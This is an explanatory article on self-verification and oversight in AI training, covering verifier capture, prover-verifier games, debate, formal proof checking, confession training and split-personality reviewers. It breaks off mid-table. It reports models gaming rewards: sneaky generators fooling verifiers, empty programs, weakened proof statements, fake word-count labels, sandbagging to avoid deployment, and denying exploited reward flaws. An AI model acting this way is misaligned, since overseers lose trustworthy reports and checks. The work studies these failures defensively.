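The frozen verifier could not become more lenient, so the generator must have found outputs that the verifier already overrated. This exploitation of a fixed verifier requires only the first term of the gradient. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 38 contain ordinary mistakes and two contain a mistake the verifier always misses. The verifier approves 95% of the right answers and 10% of the ordinary mistakes, so the average reward is about 0.63. If training then replaces 28 of the ordinary mistakes with the kind the verifier misses, the average reward rises to 0.88. The number of right answers is still 60, but the false-accept rate has risen from 14.5% to 77.5%. Undetected mistakes also receive a higher average reward than right answers (1 versus 0.95), so further training may replace right answers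 as well.

Sharing weights adds a second route, because updates to the generator can also alter the verifier. To detect this, Chen and Pan built a test before training, with 300 prompts that each had a good image and a bad one. They measured how often the verifier scored a good image above a bad one, where 0.5 is chance. The frozen verifier stayed at 0.812, while the shared verifier fell to a median of 0.630 over five runs, with a best run of 0.669. The shared verifier ranked the same images less accurately because the generator's updates had damaged it.

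Freezing the verifier keeps training from changing it, but the generator can still learn to exploit its errors. As the generator changed, the frozen verifier became a poor judge of its images. The rank correlation between the verifier's scores and the average score from three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this decline, because the verifier still scored 0.812 on the old images.

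Chen and Pan tried updating the verifier periodically over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they trained it on the generator's latest images, using the verifier's own labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered after each update and then fell during the next round. The recoveries weakened, with the peak dropping from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth. New images alone did not help much, because the old verifier's labels still determined which of them counted as good.

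### How much damage each route causes

In the image study, exploitation caused most of the measured damage. On both benchmarks, the loss with a frozen verifier was about four fifths of the loss with a shared one. In a separate set of runs, measured by the three outside scorers, the loss with a frozen verifier was about half of the loss with a shared one.

Zhu and colleagues found a different balance in an experiment with text. Llama-3.1-8B answered safety-related prompts, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgements for three rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the reference judge for both the answers and the verdicts. The researchers also reversed some of the model's verdicts to test the effect of less reliable self-judgement.

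When the altered verdicts agreed with GPT-5 72.1% of the time, answer quality fell by 13.3 points over the three rounds, with about half a point lost in the first update. After that update, quality fell another 12.8 points with a shared verifier and 0.1 points with a frozen one. When agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 points with a shared verifier and 6.0 with a frozen one. Most of the damage therefore came from feedback, in which the generator's updates changed the verifier that produced the next round of labels.

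The two studies' results may differ because the text generator had only three rounds to find a frozen verifier's weak points, while the image generator had 2,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues also corrupted the labels from the start, so the shared verifier learned from bad labels immediately.

Answer quality sometimes rose even with shared weights. When the researchers left Llama's verdicts unaltered, the verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. With training, agreement rose to 91.1% and answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. When initial agreement was about 80%, quality barely changed, and when it was lower, quality fell. The threshold was different for a smaller Llama model, so developers cannot assume that 80% is safe for other models. They would need a trusted outside judge to find the right level for each one.

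Outside judges can miss the resulting errors as well. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model trained on its own verdicts, whose verifier scores rose by 0.14 while its accuracy stayed flat. A control run used the same data and algorithm but rewarded the model for matching the known answer. Its accuracy rose by 0.03, and the verifier's scores barely changed. The share of the self-judged model's wrong answers that a Llama judge accepted rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that a Gemma judge accepted rose from 76% to 92%. After the first round, judges from all three model families newly accepted 255 answers, including 117 that none of them had accepted before.

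Training a generator against one verifier can produce errors that other verifiers also accept, even though nobody trained the generator to deceive them. Asking a second model may therefore fail to detect verifier capture.

### Locking the verifier and adding outside scores

Chen and Pan's repair deals with alteration and exploitation separately. For the first 250 steps, the verifier changes along with the generator. After that, the system scores images with a saved copy of the verifier. Locking the verifier removed 89% of the extra gap between self-scores and outside scores that sharing had caused. But the outside scores still fell about as much as they did with a verifier frozen from the start.

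To counter exploitation, the researchers replaced some of the verifier's scores with scores from three outside models trained to predict human preferences. The table shows how the average score from these models changed over training, in standardised units. Chen and Pan treat a fall of up to 0.17 as no meaningful loss.

| Images with outside scores | Locked verifier | Shared verifier |
|---|---|---|
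| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

Outside scores on one image in 16 were enough to prevent a meaningful loss when the verifier was locked, but even one in four was not enough when the verifier was shared. In the shared case, the outside scores had to counter continuing damage to the verifier as well as exploitation.

A common alternative is to penalize the generator for moving too far from its original behavior. Chen and Pan tried seven settings of this penalty with a shared verifier, with five runs of each. In all 35 runs, the generator either learned less than in the run with sparse outside scores or lost quality. The faulty images were still typical of what the original model might draw, so the penalty held back useful changes along with harmful ones.

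The full method also selects images to send for outside scoring, picking those whose scores have risen most from the locked copy of the verifier to the current shared one. It then uses the outside scores to correct the scores of other images. In a further change, the locked verifier scores several partly noised versions of each image as well as the finished one. The table shows how the resulting generators did on the two benchmarks, neither of which supplied rewards.

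| Source of reward for Scale-RAE | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Locked verifier, no outside scores | 44.9 | 74.5 |
| Locked verifier, outside scores on 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 |
| Full method, outside scores on 1 in 64 | 53.5 | 78.0 |
| Full method, outside scores on 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 80.1 |
| Full method, outside scores on 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 |
| The three outside scorers on every image | 51.5 | 77.8 |
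| A separate vision-language model on every image | 56.0 | 79.0 |

At a rate of one image in 16, the full method used outside scores for about 1,300 of the 21,000 images generated after the lock. It gave better results than having the separate vision-language model judge every image, and each training step took 2.9 seconds instead of 10.4. But much of that advantage came from scoring the noised versions, which the outside model did not do. Without that feature, the method did slightly worse than the outside model. The experiment shows that sparse outside scores can keep a self-verifier useful, but not that reducing outside checks improves results by itself.

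The result also held for Show-o2, an image generator with a different design. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with a locked verifier alone and rose to 79.2 with the full method at a ratio of one in 16. Both models are fairly small and were judged on how well their images match prompts, so the ratio may not carry over to tasks such as security reviews or medical advice.

When the three preference models supplied rewards for every image, their average rating rose by 1.39 units, compared with 0.34 under the full method, which had them score one image in 16. But the images did much worse on the benchmarks, apparently because the generator had begun to exploit the outside scorers too. An overseer who supplies rewards therefore also needs a measure that isn't used in training.

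*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. Such a model can raise its score by adding self-praise to its predictions without making them more accurate. The remedy is again to add evidence that the generator's praise can't affect, in this case a rule-based check that supplies part of the reward.

### Empty programs

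Joint training can go wrong even when the verifier's verdicts are accurate. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and compare pairs of its own solutions. Test cases determined which programs were correct, and the verifier earned its reward by scoring those high and the others low.

When both programs in a pair are wrong, the verifier can judge them more easily if they are obviously wrong. Singh and colleagues warn that the generator may then start writing empty or trivial programs, which the verifier can reject with confidence. Suppose the two roles' rewards are added with equal weight. A model that solves 10% of the problems and scores 0.70 for its verdicts has a total of 0.80. If it writes only empty programs and rejects them all, it solves no problems, but every verdict is correct and its total rises to 1.00.

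Singh and colleagues' remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. They also reward a verdict only if its score is within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this rule, the verifier tended to settle on a middling score for everything.

The paper describes the empty-program loop but does not measure how often it occurs. In programming, the repaired joint method solved 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems on three benchmarks than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Both methods had eight attempts per problem during training, and the joint method used four of them for verdicts, so practice at comparing programs seems to have improved the model's ability to write them.

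The remedy leaves a gap in oversight because the verifier is never trained on pairs in which both programs are wrong. A user with a very hard problem may have only wrong programs to choose from.

### Agreement on wrong answers

A reward can depend on the model's weights even without a verifier. In the consensus trap, for example, the model's own most common answer serves as the label. Suppose a model answers a question 32 times, giving one wrong answer 14 times, the right answer 10 times and various others eight times. If each answer earns 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.44. If training makes the model give that wrong answer 30 times out of 32, the average reward rises to 0.94, although the right answer now appears at most twice.

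*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses how this collapse can spread. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, an update on one can change its answers to others, including problems where the vote was right.

CoVerRL tries to break this loop by dropping a question when its verifier rejects most of the majority solutions it checks. Pan and colleagues, who developed CoVerRL, tested it on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With majority votes alone, about 70% of the labels were correct, and this did not improve. With the verifier, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards were correct throughout training. Across three models, average accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points higher than with votes alone.

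To discourage leniency, the verifier's training uses equal numbers of examples labeled "correct" and "incorrect", so approving everything earns only half the available reward. In a version that lacked this balance and also used a different training algorithm, the verifier came to reject everything, and the model's final accuracy then fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

Freezing the verifier did not help here. After checking and revising its answers to a set of competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% when the verifier kept learning and 64.6% when it was frozen. Voting alone gave 65.0%. Freezing preserves whatever skill a verifier already has, and this one had little. Chen and Pan's frozen verifier could already rank images usefully, so freezing it preserved more skill.

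Even after training, CoVerRL's verifier caught only about half of the wrong answers, up from 22%, while rejecting about 5% of right ones. The wrong answers that passed went back into training as correct examples.

### How much outside information the repairs use

CoVerRL shows that joint training can be stabilised, at least for a time, without outside labels or scores. Llama-3.1-8B also improved over three rounds when it trained only on its own unaltered verdicts. V1, Soft-SVeRL and Chen and Pan's method all used some outside information. V1 relies on it most, since test cases determine the rewards for both programs and verdicts. Soft-SVeRL uses outside checklists and labelled verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with ones from the starting model cut the final score from 82.4% to 75.1%. Chen and Pan's method needed the least outside information per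 output, with scores on one image in 16 and some benefit even when only one in 64 was scored.

These amounts are enough to keep training on course, but trusting each result takes more. In the image study, about 94% of the images after the lock never received an outside score. That is acceptable for training but might not be for a system whose rare errors are dangerous.

Evaluation needs outside information even when training does not. Pan and colleagues used answer keys to show that CoVerRL's labels had improved. Dash and colleagues found the fall to 55.1% because software could check the instructions, and Chen and Pan used benchmarks and human raters. Judged by the models' own rewards, the failed runs would have appeared to be making progress.

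## Verifiers trained against a generator that tries to fool them

Generators often learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes even when nobody intends it, but some researchers train them to do so deliberately. They reward the generator for convincing the verifier that wrong answers are right, reward the verifier only for accurate verdicts, and use the successful deceptions to train the next verifier. A verifier that becomes more lenient then earns less reward, which removes one of the main dangers of joint training.

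### Completeness and soundness

The idea comes from theoretical computer science, where a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. The prover corresponds to the generator. Let *c*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if answer *y* to problem *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The pair has completeness if a helpful generator *h* always gives a right answer that the verifier accepts:

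$$c(x,h(x))=v(x,h(x))=1\quad\text{for every }x.$$

The verifier has soundness if no generator can get a wrong answer past it:

$$c(x,y)=0\;\Rightarrow\;v(x,y)=0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and }y.$$

A useful verifier needs both properties, since one that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

A sound verifier would approve no wrong answers, so its approval could be trusted on easy and hard problems alike, even if the generator was trying to deceive it or shared its weights. People want verifiers to be independent largely because they cannot count on them to be sound.

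### Why the verifier has to move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a training method for small neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question with the help of a message from the generator. Its training rewards the correct answer, while the generator's training always rewards "yes". With *z* for the message, *y* for the correct answer and *p*<sub>v</sub> for the probability the verifier assigns to an answer, each network minimises its own loss:

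$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(\text{yes}\mid x,z)\big].$$

Both networks gain from a convincing message when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the generator gains only by deceiving the verifier.

The outcome depends on which network settles on its strategy first. Suppose the generator goes first and half the correct answers are yes. If its messages contain no information, the verifier can only assign 50% to yes every time, and the generator's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% to yes when yes is correct and 10% when it isn't, the loss rises to 1.20. The generator therefore does best by sending uninformative messages, a strategy Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

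If the verifier commits to a way of checking first, a generator trained to get a yes has to supply evidence that passes the check. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this version are exactly the complete and sound ones, provided the verifier chooses before seeing the question. When both networks choose at once, a sound method of checking is still stable, but so is a verifier that ignores every message. A verifier that sees the question before choosing its strategy can adopt the right answer without learning to check anything.

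In one experiment, each image contained a single plus sign, in red or blue. The verifier could see only part of the image and relied on the generator to show it where to look. The generator learned to point to the blue plus if there was one and otherwise to the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to accept only when the patch contained a blue plus.

The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the generator further and then by adjusting the messages directly. The verifier rejected nearly every false claim. Another verifier, trained jointly with a generator rewarded only for the correct answer, rejected none of them, so it worked only when the generator cooperated.

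### Helpful and sneaky solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applied the method to language models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers prompted the generator to play either a helpful role, in which it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or a sneaky role, in which it tried to get incorrect ones accepted. Both roles used the same weights, and the verifier was a separate and usually much smaller model.

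Let *h* and *s* be the helpful and sneaky solutions to a problem, and let *v* now be a score between 0 and 1. In the theoretical version of the game, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{ver}}=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,h),c(x,h))\big]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x,s),c(x,s))\big],$$

where ℓ is a penalty that disappears only when the score matches the truth. The generator's reward is

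$$R_{\text{gen}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,h),c(x,h))\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(v(x,s),1-c(x,s))\big].$$

The function *r* gives a higher reward to any solution that fits the role than to any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, the reward rises with the verifier's score.

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. They used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, drawn from the original generator and the generators of earlier rounds. They then froze the verifier and trained the generator against it on a different set of problems. They added the generator's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models returned to their starting weights each time, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

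In practice, the generator's reward differed somewhat from the theory. The researchers compared each solution's score with the average for its batch. The table shows the rewards for a solution that scores 0.8 above the average and for any solution at or below the average.

| Solution | Score relative to the average | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
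| Right or wrong | 0 or below | −1 | −1 |

The flat penalty in the last row makes being convincing more important than fitting the role. When the researchers put the role first instead, the sneaky generator did not consistently take longer to fool later verifiers. They suspect the two roles drifted into different writing styles, and the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

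Early sneaky solutions were often nonsense, but later ones could go wrong in a single step. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. A sneaky solution from a later round gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

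The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky generators to attack them, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth of that power remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4.

A verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust from round to round. The settings may have been wrong for that size, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, adversarial training is least effective for self-verifiers, which resemble their generators most closely.

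### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. When they trained a generator only to reach correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With helpful solutions from the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as those from the original generator, which solved far fewer problems.

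The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. This result is less reliable because it comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the earlier rounds first. But it is what one would expect if hurried people tend to miss the same flaws as a small model. Training against the small verifier made honest solutions easier for people to check, but it also made dishonest ones harder for them to catch, even as the verifier itself became harder to fool.

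### Separating the solver from the explanation

The helpful generator's solutions were readable, but it solved fewer problems than a generator trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful generator and 80% for the other, and propose to avoid the loss by dividing the generator's work between two models.

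A solver is first trained only to reach right answers, then frozen. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier is still rewarded for telling right answers from wrong ones. Completeness now requires the verifier to accept the faithful translation whenever its answer is right, but doesn't require the solver to always be right.

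Kim and Lee tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Training raised the solver's accuracy on the test problems from 9.6% to 57.0%, and its solutions scored 56.9% after translation. A generator trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

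The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it almost inevitably kept the solver's accuracy too, which makes the accuracy figure less impressive. It matters more whether people can check the translations more easily, but Kim and Lee did no human tests. They observe only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. The ordinary game may also have done poorly because its generator had no room to reason before writing its solution. The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, so the verifier would often face a well-presented argument for a wrong answer.

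### How far the adversary can be trusted

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier has some of the properties that make oversight independent. It has its own weights, and its reward depends only on the accuracy of its verdicts. But one developer chose the problems, trained both models and decided when to stop, so no one outside the developer had control over the game.

The adversary is also a limited test of the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against generators of the same model family as the helpful one, because people will use those generators' answers. Success is therefore little evidence that the verifier would withstand a more capable generator released a year later. They also write that, even within the family, there is no simple way to check a verifier against every possible sneaky generator. Anil and colleagues partly address this by freezing the verifier and giving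 the attacker more resources, but an attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000.

Training also requires known correct answers, because both models' rewards depended on them. Without them, nobody could tell which of the sneaky generator's answers were wrong, and errors that the two models share would go uncorrected. Kirchner and colleagues hope that verifiers trained on many subjects with known answers will also work on subjects without them, but they used only one set of fairly easy problems and did not test this.

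Their theorem has a further gap. It states that a game in which the verifier moves first has reached a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold, but the proof assumes that the generator could be any function from problems to solutions. If some wrong solution would fool the verifier, such a generator would find it and earn more by switching to it, so the outcome would not be stable. A real model may never find it. If a sneaky generator has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a particular convincing falsehood on each attempt, it has about a 0.1% chance of writing it even once in a million attempts. Training would appear to have settled while the flaw remained, and a better generator might find it immediately. The theorem also does not guarantee that training real networks will reach a stable outcome.

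The method therefore makes errors of known kinds rarer and deception more expensive. It can't certify that no wrong answer will pass.

### Two copies and an outside judge

Debate also uses opposing rewards, but a separate judge gives the verdict. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two agents, which can be copies of one model, argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which is right. The judge can be a person, whom the debaters' training does not change.

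In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier evaluates one solution at a time, without being given any objections to it. In a debate between two copies of a model, the second copy is rewarded for finding the flaw in the first copy's answer. Debate could also help with the informed oversight problem, in which the generator has information that the overseer lacks. For example, if one copy defends a story as original, the other is rewarded for naming the obscure book it came from, provided it can recognize the source.

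The early experiments that Kirchner and colleagues review had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that arguments between human debaters did not make time-limited human judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained models only to be persuasive, without ground truth, and found that the models' debates helped both people and weaker models reach the right answer.

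In these experiments, the debaters mostly argued over questions about a fictional story and supported their arguments largely with verified quotations from it. Their advantage over the judge was that they could read the text. In mathematics, a debater's advantage may instead be greater skill, and the judge may be unable to follow either side.

Two copies of a model also have the same blind spots. If neither notices an error, neither can point it out to the judge, no matter how strongly training rewards finding errors. Debate still depends on an outside judge, though it can reduce the judge's work.

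### A verifier that never learns

Formal proof checkers come closest to soundness. In a language such as Lean or Rocq, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program confirms that it does. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that this suits language models because if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Training does not change the checker, and persuasive explanations have no effect on it.

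The generator can therefore be enormous, unreliable or dishonest. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A reader can trust the result without reading those lines, but does need to know that the statement at the end is Fermat's, which takes one line to write in ordinary notation.

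Software is harder because what a program should do can rarely be stated in one line. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that applied Claude to 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq to prove them. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

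EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 places where a test enters a library, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, whereas a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since even a 20-byte input has about 10<sup>48</sup> possible values. Further opinions from models would add little to the checker's result on whether the program exits normally.

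The proofs do not establish that the libraries work correctly. For example, a library that reads dates could turn every date into 1 January without crashing. The proofs also do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists what people must still trust after a proof has passed: the definitions, the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and the proof software, which could contain a bug that a language model exploits. Proving properties of compiled programs removes the need to trust the compiler or a model of the original programming language. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

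A generator that can't fool the checker may still succeed by changing the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. In their example, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false step that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption. This made the false step a provable theorem, which a proof checker would correctly accept.

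Such mistranslations are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

Anthropic's project reduced this risk by taking the statements from existing tests, so the model that wrote the proofs did not choose what to prove. Someone must still decide whether "does not crash" is the property that matters, and whether the formal statement captures it. Another language model can help check the statement, but then the verifier is fallible again. Tolmach and Klaus describe another study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications written by language models.

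## Training a model to report its own faults under a separate reward

A proof checker is hard to fool partly because it shares nothing with the generator. Some researchers instead have one model both do the work and report on it, because the model may know things about its work that no outsider does. They reward the two outputs separately. This design aims mainly at one of the properties that make a verifier independent, a reward that does not depend on the generator's success.

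### A second output

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer when prompted by a system message. In the confession, the model lists the stated and implied instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and how well the confession covers the uncertainties.

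The answer earns a reward for being correct, helpful, safe and so on, and the confession cannot change that reward. A model that cheats on a task and then admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns the confession reward too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator also earned a reward for assessing its own work, but that reward and the reward for the proof were combined into one total.

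Separating the rewards also prevents a problem that Singh and colleagues feared in V1, where a generator could raise its total reward by writing empty programs that were easy to judge. The confession reward applies only to the confession, so the model gains nothing by giving answers whose faults are easy to report. But both rewards update the same weights, so training the model to confess could unintentionally change its answers.

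### When an admission pays

A model that learns to trick the grader of its answers might also learn to trick the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues don't assume that the second judge is harder to trick. They imagine a coding problem on which the model has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training on the answer's reward will favor tricking the grader.

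When the model writes its confession, denying that it cheated may again fool the judge half the time. A true admission is easier to support, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge can check that one fault instead of searching the whole answer for unknown ones. If the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time, the model earns more reward on average by admitting that it cheated than by denying it.

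The table shows this calculation for a judge that accepts 90% of true admissions, with each reward worth 1. The second row assumes that the model loses its reward for the answer if it admits a fault.

| Rule | Cheat and admit | Cheat and deny |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission forfeits the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

More generally, let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission and *d* the probability that it detects a false denial. Admitting the fault pays better when

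$$a>1-d.$$

A judge that accepts 95% of true admissions therefore needs to catch only a little more than 5% of false denials. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, where admitting a flaw raised the generator's reward only if the verifier would find the flaw more than half the time. The generator's admission there did not change the verifier's score for the proof, whereas a confession can direct the judge to the fault.

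### One weak judge for both outputs

OpenAI tested this reasoning by deliberately using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set word counts for each sentence. In one, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length. The letter's first sentence is labeled "(12)" but has 11 words.

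As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules, but the model confessed to a growing share of them, eventually close to 100%. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model reported that it had tried to alternate the counts and had labelled the sentences, but had failed.

This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade answers can still be strong enough to reward honest confessions. But a wrong word count is an unusually easy fault to check, since anyone can confirm it in seconds once they know which sentence to count. The rise also doesn't show how much the confession reward contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat the run with the same training on answers but no reward for confessions.

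### What confessions miss

OpenAI also tested the method on tasks unlike those used in training, designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of faults that went unreported therefore depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess 22% of its faults.

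Nearly all the misses came from what OpenAI calls genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. A separate reward cannot help much here, because it only encourages the model to report faults it has detected.

In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. Even before training, when the model had behaved well, it usually said so or didn't raise the matter. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to say that the behavior had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This change is useful to an overseer, but it may reflect greater care more than greater honesty. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies about its faults.

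After training, the model's confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as misses, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. But the motive matters more to an overseer than the wrong answers, because it suggests what the model might do on other tests.

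Another limit is that a confession covers a list of objectives, so a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The reasoning a model writes before answering can reveal such problems, and Barak and colleagues want overseers to use both this reasoning and confessions. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning.

Simply asking a model for a second report may achieve very little. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an agent's work in which a database query never returned, followed by a question that only this query could answer. The model had to attach a structured record to its answer, with a place for anything unresolved. In 70 cases, it recorded that nothing was unresolved. In the other 30, it mentioned the missing data in both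 the record and the answer, so no record disclosed a gap that the answer had left out.

The model could recognise the gap, since in an earlier check it had said "yes" for all 110 logs when asked directly whether any data was missing. The record differed from a confession because the model wrote it in the same pass as the answer, without separate training or a separate reward. Rocchia's experiment can't show which of these differences matters, and it covers one model and one scenario.

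### Access to the model's internal states

Barak and colleagues give another reason for having the model report its own faults. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it reads or writes. When it writes a confession, it can use the activations from its answer, which may reflect considerations it never put into words. A separate monitor usually sees only the text. In the example of the story copied from an obscure book, the model might still have access to some trace of the source when it confesses.

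Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this access helps. They suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts.

A second method centres on access. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains an "honest persona" into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. Afterwards, a special marker replaces the end of the model's turn, the adapter comes on, and the model receives an instruction on what to look for, such as flattery or cheating. The model then writes a review of its answer that ends in "pass" or "fail". Software deletes the review before the conversation continues.

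Training the reviewer can't change what users receive, because the adapter is off while the model answers. Dietz and colleagues point out that confession training lacks this guarantee, since it adjusts the same weights that produce the answers. With the adapter, developers could make the honest persona as suspicious as they like without making the answers worse. But later training of the generator could still change the reviewer's knowledge and judgments.

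To create the training examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, the second set might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The model under study responded to both sets, and Claude, which could compare the responses, wrote the review that the honest persona should have given.

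### A model trained to hide what it does

The main test used an open replica, built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, of a model that Anthropic had designed for auditing research. In training, the replica learned about invented flaws in a reward model, such as a preference for responses that mention countries' populations. It also learned to exploit these flaws and to deny doing so. Since the flaws are fictional, an outsider has no particular reason to see a stray population figure as cheating.

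Half the responses in the test exploited one of the flaws. The table shows how often each reviewer failed those responses and passed the others. In the "masked" versions, the adapter stays off until the review starts.

| Reviewer | Bad responses caught | Good responses passed |
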